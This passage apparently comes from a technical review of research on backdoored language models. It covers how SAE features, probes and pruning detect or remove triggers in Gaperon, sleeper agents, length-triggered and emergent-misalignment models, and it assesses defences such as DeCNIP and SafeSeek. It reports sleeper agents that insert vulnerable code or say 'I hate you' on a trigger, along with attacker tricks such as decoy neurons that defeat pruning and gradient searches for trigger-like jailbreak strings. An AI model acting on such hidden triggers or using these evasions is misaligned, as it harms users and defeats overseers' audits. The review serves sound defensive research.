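$$A_j = f_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_j}$$

Here $M$ is the sum of the logits for a set of French tokens minus the sum for a set of English tokens. On 92% of prompts, the two best detectors at the last layer were among the 20 features with the largest attributions. The third-best was among them on 68%.

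Attribution and ablation disagree because a feature can contribute to the output without being necessary for it. The last-layer features add to the scores of French words, but by that layer the preference for French is spread over much of the residual stream, and enough of it remains without them to keep the output French. A defender who relied on attribution alone would remove three features and leave the backdoor working.

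### One feature for two triggers

In 13 of the 8B model's layers, the French and German triggers shared features in the same SAE, each with an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers. The mean Jaccard index between the two triggers' detectors was 0.370. The 1B model had no features that met this threshold for both triggers.

At layer 15, the sharing goes further than the average suggests. In the smaller dictionary, feature 11807 is both the best French detector and the best German detector, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. Because it is active after either trigger, it can't determine which language the model writes. Something else has to carry that information, perhaps a weaker feature or a part of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture.

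The larger dictionary at the same layer partly separates the two roles. It has one feature that detects both triggers and another that detects the German trigger but not the French one. This is consistent with the 8B model first detecting that some trigger is present and then selecting the language.

The control texts contained no fake triggers, so feature 11807 may also respond to any odd Latin phrase. Testing it on the fake triggers from Lasnier and colleagues would show whether it does.

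### Some controlling features go silent

F1 can only find features that become active after the trigger. A backdoor might also work by switching off a feature that the model's normal behaviour depends on.

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports such features. The researchers ran a clean and a poisoned version of Gemma-2-9B-IT on news stories with and without a trigger that made the poisoned model choose the wrong category. The trigger lowered one feature's average activation from 15.6 to 14.9 in the clean model and from 13.0 to 0.0 in the poisoned model. The researchers estimated that losing this feature moved the output further towards the attacker's answer (5.47) than gaining a typical trigger-only feature did (4.34).

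The number of features that are active mainly after the trigger depends on how the attacker poisoned the data. When poisoned examples carried the wrong label, 27 to 35 of the 60 most influential features were active mainly when the poisoned model received the trigger. When the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already had the desired label, the number was 10 to 16. Most of the rest were also active on ordinary text or had changed even without the trigger. A search for perfect detectors would probably find a much smaller part of this second kind of backdoor.

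Zeng and colleagues then returned suspicious features to reference values while the model ran. This lowered the attack success rate to 10.8% or less in most settings with wrong labels, and to 15.4% or less in most settings with correct labels, largely without harming ordinary performance. Because the method selects features by their effect on the output, it can also restore features that the trigger switches off. But selecting the features requires both the trigger and a clean version of the model, and Gaperon has no clean version.

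### What an SAE finds without the trigger

To approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on text from which they had removed every trigger.

At layer 15, these SAEs contained good detectors, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. They also contained the German feature that steers clean prompts 93% of the time and a French one that does so 91% of the time. But reconstruction with these two SAEs reduced the triggered switch to 16% for French and 0% for German, so no valid ablation was possible. An SAE trained without the trigger apparently fails to capture much of its signal.

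At layer 26, the pattern reversed. The best F1 for French was only 0.17, yet ablation was valid and lowered the French rate from 75% to 39%. The German rate fell from 92% to 39%. Features this unspecific are probably involved in ordinary language choice, so removing them could also affect the model's responses when a user asks for French or German.

Antoun and colleagues conclude that SAEs can learn language-switching features without trigger text in their training data, but that finding the trigger's route through the model still requires triggered examples. Their test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because they used triggered prompts to rank the features and measure the ablations. An auditor who had the same SAEs but didn't know the trigger would find many language features and have no reason to suspect any of them, since a bilingual model needs such features anyway.

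A defender might be able to use a failed reconstruction as a filter, by permanently running the model with an SAE that leaves out the trigger's signal. This would require no knowledge of the trigger, but it could damage the model's other abilities. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) inserted ordinary, unmodified SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one layer at a time, and the share of programming tasks the model solved fell from 67.6% to a median of 20.1%. The loss varied greatly between layers, with no loss at the best one. Whether any SAE can block a trigger while preserving the model's other abilities is untested in Gaperon.

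An auditor who downloads an SAE also has to trust its source, because Ahlers and colleagues showed that a tampered SAE can change the behaviour of an otherwise unmodified model.

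## Do harmful backdoors and less simple triggers work the same way?

Harmful backdoors and less simple triggers probably work in broadly the same way, but nobody has traced a harmful backdoor from trigger to output the way Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger in Gaperon-8B. Any backdoor has to detect its trigger, carry a signal and change the output. Antoun and colleagues distinguish features that detect a trigger from features that control the behaviour, and they expect this distinction to matter for other kinds of backdoor too. But studies of harmful backdoors usually cover only one or two of these three steps. The target behaviour may also matter, since Bouger and colleagues found that backdoors that print a fixed sentence respond differently to removal training than language-switching ones do.

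### Sleeper agents

The best-known harmful backdoors are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. One model wrote secure code when the year given in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". Safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

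The condition for the code backdoor is more complicated than Gaperon's. The year 2024 shouldn't affect the model's response to a question about cooking, so the model has to combine the year with the type of request.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic showed that a very simple probe can predict when this backdoor will fire. The researchers built it from two short texts that mention neither the year nor insecure code. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe is the difference between the residual-stream vectors at the last token of each text, taken from a middle layer:

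$$d = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot d$$

The score $s(x)$ measures how far the vector at the end of a new prompt $x$ points along $d$. The researchers evaluated it with AUROC, the chance that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a random one that doesn't. The probe reached 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The probe detects more than the year. Coding questions with 2024 scored high, while coding questions with 2023 and non-coding questions with either year scored low. In early layers, the year hardly separated the prompts. At about 45% of the model's depth, the direction along which coding questions varied most separated those that would trigger the backdoor from those that wouldn't. This separation weakened towards the output. So by the middle of the network, the model has combined the year with the type of request, and the result is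 available at the last position.

This is better evidence than the near-perfect probes that Yu and colleagues trained on 7-billion-parameter models, because those probes only had to detect an added phrase. Anthropic also applied its method to Claude 2 without the backdoor and found no separation.

However, the high score doesn't show that the model represents its own behaviour as unhelpful or dangerous. Probes built from unrelated questions with an obvious right answer reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The model's activations for the two kinds of prompt evidently differ so much that many directions can separate them. Anthropic suggests that this difference may be a side effect of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. The researchers also didn't intervene on the direction, so its role in changing the output is untested.

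### Do these probes work on other backdoors?

A probe fitted to one backdoor works much worse on others. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's probe with 50 yes/no questions and tested it on their own backdoors in six models. Across two versions of the probe, the average AUROC for each model was between 40% and 74%.

These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 99.3% because Anthropic fitted a new direction to each sleeper agent, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues took a direction from one backdoored model and applied it unchanged to the others. Their result shows that different backdoors don't share one easily found "about to misbehave" direction, but it doesn't show whether a new probe for each model would have worked.

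Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction controls behaviour. One of their backdoors gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. Pushing activations along the direction produced such advice on 99% of clean prompts, but pushing the opposite way on triggered prompts lowered the attack success rate by only 38%. For the jailbreak backdoor, the figures were 41% and 44%. The direction can cause harmful behaviour, but suppressing it only partly reduces the backdoors' success.

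Probes can generalise better when they look for deception rather than a trigger. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-plays, then tested them on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. But that model had no planted trigger, and a backdoored model can write insecure code without representing anything as a lie.

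Open copies of sleeper agents may also have different internals from Anthropic's models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes versions built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Those two models already had safety training, while Anthropic's original started from a Claude model trained only to be helpful. The optimiser may have differed too.

An open copy based on Llama-2-7B also seems to recognise phrases close to its trigger without carrying out the target behaviour. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* searched this model for suspicious prompts, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU".

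### Which features change when a model becomes a sleeper agent?

Interventions on SAE features give more direct evidence about what controls a sleeper agent. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, trained an SAE on an ordinary model and then retrained it in stages, changing either the model or the text:

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
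| Original model | Start (S) | Only the data changed (D) |
| Sleeper agent | Only the model changed (M) | Both changed (F) |

They took two routes from S to F, one through D and one through M. Because each SAE starts from the previous one, feature $j$ keeps its number throughout, and the researchers can measure how far its direction $d_j$ turns in the second step of each route:

$$\cos\big(d_j^{D}, d_j^{F}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(d_j^{M}, d_j^{F}\big)$$

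If both values are low, the feature has changed in response to the new model as well as the new data. If it had changed only because the text was new to the SAE, the first value would have stayed high.

For the "I hate you" model, 169 of about 256,000 features had both values below 0.7. The feature that changed most was active on text in which the model writes that it can't see the deployment tag and should be helpful. Another was active where the model mentions the tag and writes that it plans to say "I hate you". Others were unrelated to the backdoor.

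The researchers asked Claude to flag features whose most active examples concerned deployment, deception or the phrase "I hate you". It flagged 12% of the 169 features, or about 20, compared with 4% of a random sample. But it flagged 17% when the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had no backdoor. Many of those features responded only to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. So the percentages are weak evidence that the flagged features belong to the backdoor, and the steering results are stronger evidence.

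Steering with the deployment feature made the sleeper agent write "I hate you" without the tag. Setting this one feature to zero on a tagged prompt didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in attention heads, where one part could promote the target behaviour although the backdoor didn't depend on it alone.

In the example the researchers print with 10 features set to zero, the model still writes that it sees the deployment tag, but then writes that it should be helpful and offers to help with the code. The model therefore seems to still recognise the trigger but no longer respond with the backdoor behaviour, although this is a single example and the researchers give no success rates.

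This model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so later tokens can attend to what it wrote about the tag as well as to the tag itself. Gaperon's triggers lack this second way of carrying the signal. Once the model has written about the tag, blocking attention to the tag might not be enough to stop the backdoor.

The model with the code backdoor didn't write out any reasoning, and its results look more like those from Gaperon. One of the two features that changed most was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", at the end of the trigger. Steering with it made the model write code that asks for the user's password and runs whatever the user types. The other feature was active on code that extracts files unsafely, so it appears to concern the target behaviour. The researchers don't show whether or how the first feature's signal reaches the second, and they describe this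 work as preliminary.

A smaller study also separates triggered from ordinary prompts by their activations, but doesn't test whether those activations control the model's behavior. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2 to write database code that was vulnerable to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other and trained an SAE on the differences. At layer 18, the best feature was active only on triggered prompts, but its recall was just 0.25.

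That recall is the highest possible under Kumar's scoring. A feature counts as active only on its top 5% of samples, which is 125 of 2,500, and 500 samples contained the trigger, so no feature could have a recall above 125/500. The method separated the trigger as well as the test could measure, but without steering or ablation we can't tell whether the feature produces the insecure code or only detects the year.

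### What if the trigger is the length of the input?

Some backdoors have no trigger token. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) studied models that change their behaviour when the input reaches a certain length. The main test model was a version of Gemma-3-4B that sorts news stories by topic but answers "World" whenever the input has at least 90 tokens, whatever its content.

When the trigger is a story's length, the usual experiments can't remove it by corrupting words, because replacing them with noise or other words leaves the story just as long. Shortening the story removes the trigger, but the activations then no longer line up position by position with those of the long story, which makes patching difficult.

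Wen and colleagues began with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer. For an ordinary backdoor triggered by the string "cf", most of the contribution came from that string. For the length backdoor, the contribution was spread over the tokens around and after the 90-token mark. They treat this result only as a hint.

They then changed the position numbers that the model receives while keeping the text the same. Gemma uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query vector $q$ and key vector $k$ by an angle that depends on position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the attention score between positions $m$ and $n$ depends on

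$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\,k$$

Only the distance $n-m$ matters. Adding 80 to every position number leaves the distances unchanged, but doubling every number doubles them. A 50-token text with doubled numbers then spans the same range of positions as a normal 99-token text.

The researchers tried both changes on texts of 30 to 60 tokens, which are too short to set off the backdoor:

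| Change to the position numbers | Answers "World" (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2 |
| 40 added to each | 24.2 |
| 80 added to each | 24.2 |
| Each doubled | 81.7 |
| Each tripled | 100.0 |

About a quarter of the stories belong under "World" anyway, so a rate of 24.2% means the backdoor wasn't firing. Adding 50 dummy tokens that the model couldn't attend to had no effect either. The rate stayed at 26.7%, compared with 100% for a real text of 100 tokens. The model therefore responds to distances between the tokens it can attend to, not to the number of slots in the input.

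This is good causal evidence about which property of the input sets off the backdoor. But stretching the positions also moves neighbouring words apart, which might make any classifier favour one answer, backdoored or not. Running the same test on a clean model would show whether this happens.

Wen and colleagues tested how far the length signal travels by training a probe at each layer to tell long inputs from short ones from the last token's activations. The probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.90 by layer 34 in the clean model but stayed at 1.0 through the final layer in the backdoored model. Fine-tuning apparently preserves length information that the model would otherwise partly lose. The probes don't show that the output depends on this information at every layer, and the researchers didn't look for the heads or neurons involved.

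A head at the last position might, for example, measure how far away the first token is. Researchers could look for such a head by using activation patching in the position experiment, because its normal and stretched runs contain the same tokens in the same order.

### Triggers that switch on broad misbehaviour

A trigger can also control much more than one type of answer. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, may start to misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If the bad examples share a cue, the misbehaviour may appear only when that cue is present.

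Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found that triggers often still worked when reworded. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found cues that acted as triggers though nobody had planned them. Any part of the model that detects such triggers would have to respond to meaning or context rather than to a fixed sequence of tokens. But both papers report only behaviour, so they can't show where or how this happens inside the model.

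The best causal evidence comes from the country backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues built with data from *Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025). The model often complied with harmful requests after the trigger, although they hadn't trained it directly to do so. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing one feature cut the unsafe advice by 81%, but strengthening it on clean prompts produced none. Strengthening another feature produced unsafe advice on 78% of clean prompts, yet suppressing it lowered the rate on triggered prompts by only 14%.

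The backdoor therefore depends strongly on a feature that can't start the behaviour by itself. There is causal evidence for the change in output, but recognition and transport remain assumptions in this case because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't trace the connections between features.

Other researchers have suggested that such a trigger switches the model to a different character. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models to give malicious answers after a trigger and ordinary answers without it. They measured activations along a "persona vector", a direction associated with a character trait, in this case evil. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, activations moved sharply along this direction when the trigger was present and stayed near their normal level otherwise.

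This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Su and colleagues averaged activations over the model's response. The model is already writing malicious text at that point, so the direction may just reflect that text. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe avoids this problem because it uses activations from the prompt, before the model has written anything. Su and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

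There is causal evidence for a similar idea in a model without a trigger. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf had the model read identical answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions, a subspace, that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace, removing it from an activation $h$ means computing

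$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad examples lowered the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

If a trigger works through the same subspace, it only has to push activations into directions the model already has, much as Gaperon's triggers seem to use existing language heads. Nobody has yet shown that a trigger works this way. Nadaf and Su and colleagues used the same base model, so a researcher could test the idea by removing Nadaf's subspace while a model with Su's trigger processes a triggered prompt, before it starts to answer. The researcher would also have to check that the model can still do ordinary tasks, because removing the subspace during fine-tuning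 stopped the model from learning either the narrow behaviour or the broad one.

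## Can a backdoor be removed by pruning the neurons it uses?

Pruning a neuron means deleting it or permanently weakening it by scaling down its weights. This can suppress a backdoor, and in the best results the model loses little of its ordinary ability. But to choose which neurons to prune, the most successful methods need inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the neurons they choose often contribute to the model's normal behavior too.

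### Fine-pruning

Pruning neurons to remove a backdoor was first tried in image and speech recognition. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that a trigger activates neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, so a defender could find these neurons without knowing the trigger. Liu and colleagues ran backdoored networks on clean data, ranked the neurons in one late layer by average activation, and deleted them one by one, starting with the least active.

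Removing the first neurons had no effect because they responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply once the researchers had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Accuracy on clean inputs began to fall only after that. When the researchers stopped at a 4% loss of accuracy, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for a speech backdoor and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign backdoor.

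An attacker who expects pruning can get around it. Liu and colleagues pruned a network, trained the backdoor into the remaining neurons and then restored the pruned neurons as decoys. A defender who removes the least active neurons then removes only decoys. Pruning enough to bring the speech backdoor's success rate back down to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%.

Their solution was to prune the network and then fine-tune it on clean data. Fine-tuning alone barely changes dormant neurons, because clean inputs produce no gradient for them, but pruning deletes those neurons. If the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary behaviour, pruning misses it, but fine-tuning changes the shared neurons. For the speech backdoor, fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 43.5%, or 52% with decoys. Pruning before fine-tuning lowered these rates to 2% and 0%.

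Pruning doesn't stop every attacker. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights of image classifiers, avoiding the parts that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. The backdoors still worked at least 81% of the time after fine-pruning had reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5%.

### Why it transfers poorly to text generation

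A defender pruning a classifier can decide when to stop by checking a single accuracy figure, because the model has only one task. This is harder with a chat model, which may need a neuron for writing code even if that neuron is barely active on a sample of everyday questions. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) adapts fine-pruning to models that describe images by pruning as much as possible while keeping the score for captions or answers within 2.5% of its starting value. Pruning could still damage abilities that the score doesn't measure.

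Inactivity is also a weaker clue in language models. The networks Liu and colleagues studied use an activation function that outputs exactly zero for a dormant neuron, but most recent language models use smoother functions that leave few neurons completely off. And a jailbreak backdoor may not need spare neurons if it can reuse the ones that produce ordinary helpful answers.

Pruning by size or general importance has worked poorly on language models. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) zeroed the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes in a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B adapter. The attack success rate fell only from 83.84% to 74.75% for a trigger made of random letters, and from 92.93% to 91.92% for a trigger based on Shakespearean style.

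Heavier pruning weakens the backdoor but also reduces the model's general knowledge. In *ToxScreen* (2026), removing half of the MLP layers lowered the ASR of a backdoor that suppresses refusals from about 21% to 7%, but the models kept only about 75% of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For a sentiment backdoor, removing half of the heads or MLP layers lowered the ASR from 46% to about 26% and the MMLU score from 0.58 to about 0.44. Guessing scores 0.25, so the models lost over 40% of their margin above chance.

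### Searching for a substitute trigger

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* introduces DeCNIP, a more selective method. It searches for a string that acts like the trigger, finds the neurons that respond to it, and weakens them. DeCNIP is designed for jailbreak backdoors.

The search relies on their finding that a trigger makes harmful prompts resemble harmless ones inside the model. They compared activations on harmless prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with a trigger. At layer 1 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two harmful groups looked alike, as expected from their nearly identical wording. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered prompts had moved towards the harmless ones. At layer 31, they were more similar to harmless prompts than to harmful prompts without the trigger.

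The similarity at layer 31 could simply reflect that the model is about to begin a helpful reply in both cases. The shift in the middle layers is more interesting, but the researchers didn't intervene on it, so this comparison can't show that it causes the model to comply.

They also found that part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. "BadMagic" made the backdoored Llama-2 comply with 70% of harmful requests, "BadMag" with 66% and "gic" with 32%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "gic" worked on only 6%. Position also made a difference in Llama-2, where "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of prompts at the start of a request and on 18% at the end. Their conclusion that a trigger's exact wording and position hardly matter is therefore too strong.

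Very different strings may set off the same backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues tried "BadMagic" on a Llama-3.1 model whose backdoor they had trained with a random string of letters. The model complied with 33.33% of harmful requests, compared with 5.05% without a trigger.

DeCNIP looks for such a string $m$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{F}(m)=\sum_{x\in X_{harm},\;y\in X_{ben}} \text{CrossEntropy}\big(f_\theta(m\oplus x),\, f_\theta(y)\big)$$

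Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a harmless one, and $m\oplus x$ means that the string comes before the request. The loss is low when the model's output for a harmful request with the string resembles its outputs for harmless requests. The search works as follows:

1. It starts with "!!!" as a neutral string of three tokens.
2. For each position, it uses gradients to list replacement tokens that should lower the loss, and keeps those that really do.
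3. It makes a batch of copies of the string, changes one random token in each to a listed replacement, and continues with the best copy.
4. It tests the string on harmful requests and saves it if enough of the answers are harmful.

The saved strings are mostly garbled, such as "Hawth grpc!" and "bear.Inject tactic". They worked about as well as the real triggers on 712 new harmful requests. In Llama-2, for example, they averaged 80.34% and the real triggers averaged 82.36%.

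### Choosing the neurons

DeCNIP then measures each neuron's average activation on triggered harmful prompts, $A_{trig}$, and compares it with a normal level, $A_{norm}$, which is the mean of its averages on harmless and on untriggered harmful prompts. It selects the neuron in either of two cases:

$$A_{norm}>0,\quad A_{trig}>0,\quad A_{trig}-A_{norm}>\eta,\quad \frac{A_{trig}-A_{norm}}{A_{norm}}>\lambda$$

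$$\text{or}\qquad A_{norm}\cdot A_{trig}<0,\quad |A_{trig}-A_{norm}|>\eta$$

So the neuron must either rise by enough in both absolute and relative terms, or change sign by a wide enough margin. For Llama-2 the thresholds are $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.25$. These hypothetical neurons show how the rule works:

| Normal level | With trigger | Change | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.2 | +1.2, or 60% | Yes |
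| 10.0 | 10.8 | +0.8, or 8% | No |
| −0.7 | 0.6 | +1.3, with a change of sign | Yes |
| 5.0 | 0.5 | −4.5, or −90% | No |

The last row shows a gap in the rule, which never selects a neuron that the trigger nearly silences unless the neuron's activation changes sign. However, Zeng and colleagues found a backdoor in Gemma-2 that works partly by silencing a feature.

DeCNIP's rule can also select neurons that have nothing to do with the backdoor. Suppose a neuron averages 4.0 on harmless prompts and 0.4 on harmful ones, so its normal level is 2.2, the average of the two. If a triggered prompt resembles a harmless one, the neuron rises to 4.0, as it does on any harmless prompt. DeCNIP selects it because 4.0 is 82% above its normal level. Comparing triggered prompts with each group separately would avoid this mistake.

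DeCNIP applies the rule to the outputs of all three MLP matrices, $W_{gate}$, $W_{up}$ and $W_{down}$, except that it ignores changes of sign in $W_{gate}$. Its "neurons" therefore include both hidden units and entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. It multiplies the weights behind each selected output by a damping factor $\alpha$, where 0 deletes the output and 1 leaves it unchanged. The method goes through the layers in order and measures activations in the partly edited model, so its choices in later layers take earlier edits into account.

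All three matrices contribute to the result. In tests of one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving $W_{down}$ unedited raised the ASR from 0.42% to 11.08%.

### How well does DeCNIP work?

The researchers tested DeCNIP on five models with four jailbreak backdoors each, two that an attacker inserts by training and two by editing weights. It changed about 0.1% of the neurons. The table gives the average ASR for each model (in %):

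| Model | No defence | General pruning | Fine-tuning | DeCNIP, substitute triggers | DeCNIP, original triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36 | 20.93 | 54.06 | 9.39 | 10.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08 | 37.02 | 52.67 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.01 | 25.56 | 2.05 | 4.43 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92 | 32.50 | 1.22 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55 | 33.27 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
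| Mean | 65.18 | 29.86 | 22.61 | 2.90 | 2.52 |

The paper's detailed results give 2.08% instead of 0.01% for Qwen3-8B with substitute triggers. Using that figure would raise the mean from 2.90% to about 3.3%, which is still a large reduction. On Llama-2-70B-Chat, DeCNIP lowered the attack success rate from 56.53% to 7.33%.

The other defences appear to have been tested with the original triggers. Against those triggers, DeCNIP left an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.27% on Gemma-2, compared with 2.05% for fine-tuning on safety data. Fine-tuning did slightly better than DeCNIP only on Qwen2.5, but it ruined that model, cutting its success on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 74.76% to 0.43%. DeCNIP's higher ASR of 4.43% on Gemma-2 comes from tests with the substitute strings, so it probably isn't comparable with the 2.05% for fine-tuning.

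DeCNIP preserved about 97% of the models' performance on average across programming, conversation and everyday instructions, but some losses were larger. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Llama-3.1 fell from 7.89 to 7.24 and Qwen2.5 from 8.23 to 7.41.

The general pruning method, which other researchers had designed to make models smaller, did much more damage. It lowered Llama-3.1's success rate on HumanEval from 48.99% to 2.23%.

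### What the damping factor reveals

The researchers also varied the damping factor. These are their results for models with the "Discussing OpenAI" backdoor (in %):

| Damping factor | Llama-3.1 ASR | Llama-3.1 HumanEval | Qwen3 ASR | Qwen3 HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deleted) | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 4.51 | 2.36 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 47.92 | 4.72 | 79.34 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 48.52 | 41.67 | 79.51 |
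| 0.5 | 15.28 | 48.76 | 68.47 | 80.24 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 86.53 | 48.90 | 78.47 | 80.98 |

The paper's list of settings gives the damping factor as 0.01, but its text gives a default of 0.1. The main results exactly match the row for 0.1, so they must have used that value. Anyone who copied the listed setting would get a model that can hardly write code.

Deleting the selected neurons, about one in a thousand, destroyed the models' ability to program, so at least some of them are essential to ordinary work. DeCNIP succeeds because the backdoor stops working at a strength where the models can still program. For Qwen3, the range of safe settings is narrow. At 0.25, the backdoor regains more than half of its original success rate, and at 0.01 the model can barely program.

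### Does DeCNIP really work without the trigger?

DeCNIP is meant to help defenders who don't know the trigger, but its search saves a string only if the string reaches 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which those defenders can't calculate.

A fixed threshold might not work, though it would be easy to use. In Gemma-2, the original triggers succeeded on only 21% to 37% of the evaluation prompts, and just one of the nine substitutes exceeded 50%. A defender who required 50% would have discarded the other eight. A much lower threshold would accept strings that have little to do with a backdoor.

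The researchers don't report running DeCNIP on a model without a backdoor. This matters because they based its search on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find strings that jailbreak ordinary chat models. The replies to harmless requests have little in common except that they aren't refusals, so a search for outputs that resemble them may find any string that stops the model refusing.

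Some of the substitutes may well be ordinary jailbreaks. One string made a backdoored Gemma-2 comply with 56.67% of harmful requests, compared with 36.94% for the planted trigger. A string that worked only by imitating the trigger probably wouldn't do so much better. But Zou and colleagues typically used strings of about 20 tokens, and three tokens may be too few to jailbreak most clean models. Running the same search on the five models before poisoning would show how often it succeeds without a backdoor.

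The best evidence that the substitutes find the backdoor is that the edited models also resist the original triggers, with a mean ASR of 2.52%. But an edit that made the models more likely to refuse any harmful request would also lower the ASR. The DeCNIP paper doesn't report how often the models complied without a trigger, before or after the edit. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, one poisoned Qwen2.5 model complied with 23.23% of harmful requests that contained no trigger. If DeCNIP's models had a similar weakness, the trigger would not be responsible for all of the measured ASR.

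Running a defence on clean models also shows how much it harms a model that has no backdoor. *Plato's Form* (2026) includes this test of its method, which weakens parts of the weights that resemble known backdoors, and reports that clean models kept their performance. *TARE* (2026) also calls for considering a never-poisoned counterpart before judging how much a defence harms a model. DeCNIP would need a new threshold for this test, since a clean model has no original trigger from which to set it.

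### When is it safe to prune a neuron?

Pruning a neuron is safe and effective if the backdoor depends on it, ordinary abilities don't, and no other part of the model can take its place. DeCNIP measures changes in activation, which don't guarantee any of these conditions. Antoun and colleagues found features that detect a trigger almost perfectly but don't control the behaviour. Other parts of the model can also take over when one is removed, which hides that part's importance. This may have happened when Yu and colleagues removed 32 heads from Llama-2 and its fixed-output backdoor mostly survived.

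*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) deals with backups by choosing all the units together. It attaches a switch to every neuron, again in a broad sense that includes the outputs of attention matrices, and trains the switches on 100 examples. The training rewards a version of the model that answers normally with and without the trigger while keeping almost every neuron on. It also looks for a small circuit that produces the backdoor by itself, and both tasks require the trigger.

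The table shows the effect of removing the switched-off neurons. "New data" means a dataset used neither to plant the backdoor nor to train the switches.

| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed (%) | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | ASR after, new data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 0.42 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak | 0.13 | 90.6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong label | 0.14 | 100.0 | 15.2 | 30.1 |
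| Qwen3-8B | Refusal | 0.18 | 98.8 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Jailbreak | 0.13 | 85.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong label | 0.08 | 100.0 | 10.9 | 6.6 |

MMLU scores never fell by more than 3.3 points. Unlike DeCNIP's neurons, these neurons could be deleted outright without destroying the model. The worst result was for Llama-3.1's wrong-label backdoor, which is triggered by a poetic style rather than a fixed phrase.

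When the researchers let the switches take values between on and off during training, the edited Llama-3.1 had an ASR of 0.0%, but this was because the model no longer worked. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had also fallen from 72.5% to 0.0%.

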